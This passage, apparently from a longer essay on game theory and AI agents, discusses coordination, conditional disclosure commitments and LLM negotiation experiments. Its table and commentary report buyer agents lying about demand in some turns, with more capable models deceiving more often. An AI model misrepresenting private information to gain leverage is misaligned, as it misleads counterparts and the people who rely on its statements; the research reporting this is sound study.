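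Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed a remedy called *other-play* in 2020. It randomly relabels a game's interchangeable parts during training, so agents cannot coordinate on a label such as "the third lever". Only the lever with the 0.9 reward stays recognisable, so both agents learn to pull it and score 0.9 with any new partner trained the same way.

The method requires designers to know which parts of a game are interchangeable. It also fails with a partner trained by ordinary self-play, because that partner keeps pulling a different lever. In 2025, Jha and colleagues instead trained agents with a single partner on many different tasks, which makes habits tied to one task less useful. They found that this helped the agents work with new partners.

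Language models may do better with strangers, because they already associate meanings with labels, as Llama 3's early preference for the letter A suggests. But models from different developers do not always share such preferences, as the mixed groups of Yi and Qwen agents showed.

Differences between companies' models also affect bargaining. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate supply contracts. When two companies' models swapped the roles of buyer and seller, the buyer's share of the gains changed by 7 to 18 percentage points.

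### Revealing a type on condition

Reading an agent's open program shows how the agent will act, but not necessarily what it knows. For example, the rule "start in Basque if my owner speaks it" doesn't reveal whether the owner speaks Basque. In 2023 Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton studied agents that can commit to disclosing private information only if the other agent has made a suitable commitment too. They proved that such commitments make efficient outcomes possible under certain conditions.

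The hide-or-reveal game illustrates what such a commitment could achieve. If every bilingual carried a device that revealed her type only to another device that would do the same, bilinguals would do as well as if everyone could see who was bilingual. In the earlier example, this would raise their average payoff from 2.2 to 2.9.

Like a secret handshake, the device could spread from a few users without passing a tipping point. A bilingual who carries it and otherwise hides does as well as any other hider when she meets someone without it, and earns 5 instead of 2 when she meets another carrier. This assumes that carrying the device does not itself lower her payoff and that the device cannot give false answers.

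*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. This is especially difficult for language models, whose behaviour comes from billions of parameters rather than a program that another agent can easily read. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner avoided the difficulty by having the models write short programs that played for them.

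Some experiments let AI agents choose whether to reveal their type. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the buyer knows whether demand for the product is high or low, but the seller doesn't. A buyer with high demand has a reason to pretend it is low, because a seller who knew demand was high could ask for more. Another language model classified what the buyers said in each turn.

| Average share of a buyer's turns | High demand | Low demand |
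|---|---|---|
| Truthful about demand | 48.2% | 52.1% |
| Deceptive about demand | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Revealed nothing | 47.8% | 46.5% |

Buyers of both types stayed silent almost equally often, so a seller could learn little from silence. Unlike the sellers in Grossman and Milgrom's argument, these buyers had no way to prove what they knew. More capable models tried to pass as the other type more often, in 11.1% of turns compared with 4.5% for the weakest group.

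In *Trilemma* (2026), agents running on seven models revealed a private preference in 71% of cases with no confidentiality instruction, 29% with a moderate instruction and 1% with a strict one. If this holds more widely, the share of AI agents that reveal their type may depend more on what their developers and users tell them than on the payoffs.

More disclosure does not always help. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), the experimenters controlled what agents knew about each other. When the agents traded, full disclosure reduced GPT-6 Sol's gains but increased GPT-6 Luna's.

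None of these experiments tests the hide-or-reveal game, in which two agents of the same type both gain if either reveals it. A test would give agents the payoffs from the example and vary the share who are bilingual. If the agents respond to payoffs as the model assumes, none should reveal when fewer than 25% are bilingual, and about half should reveal when 40% are bilingual.
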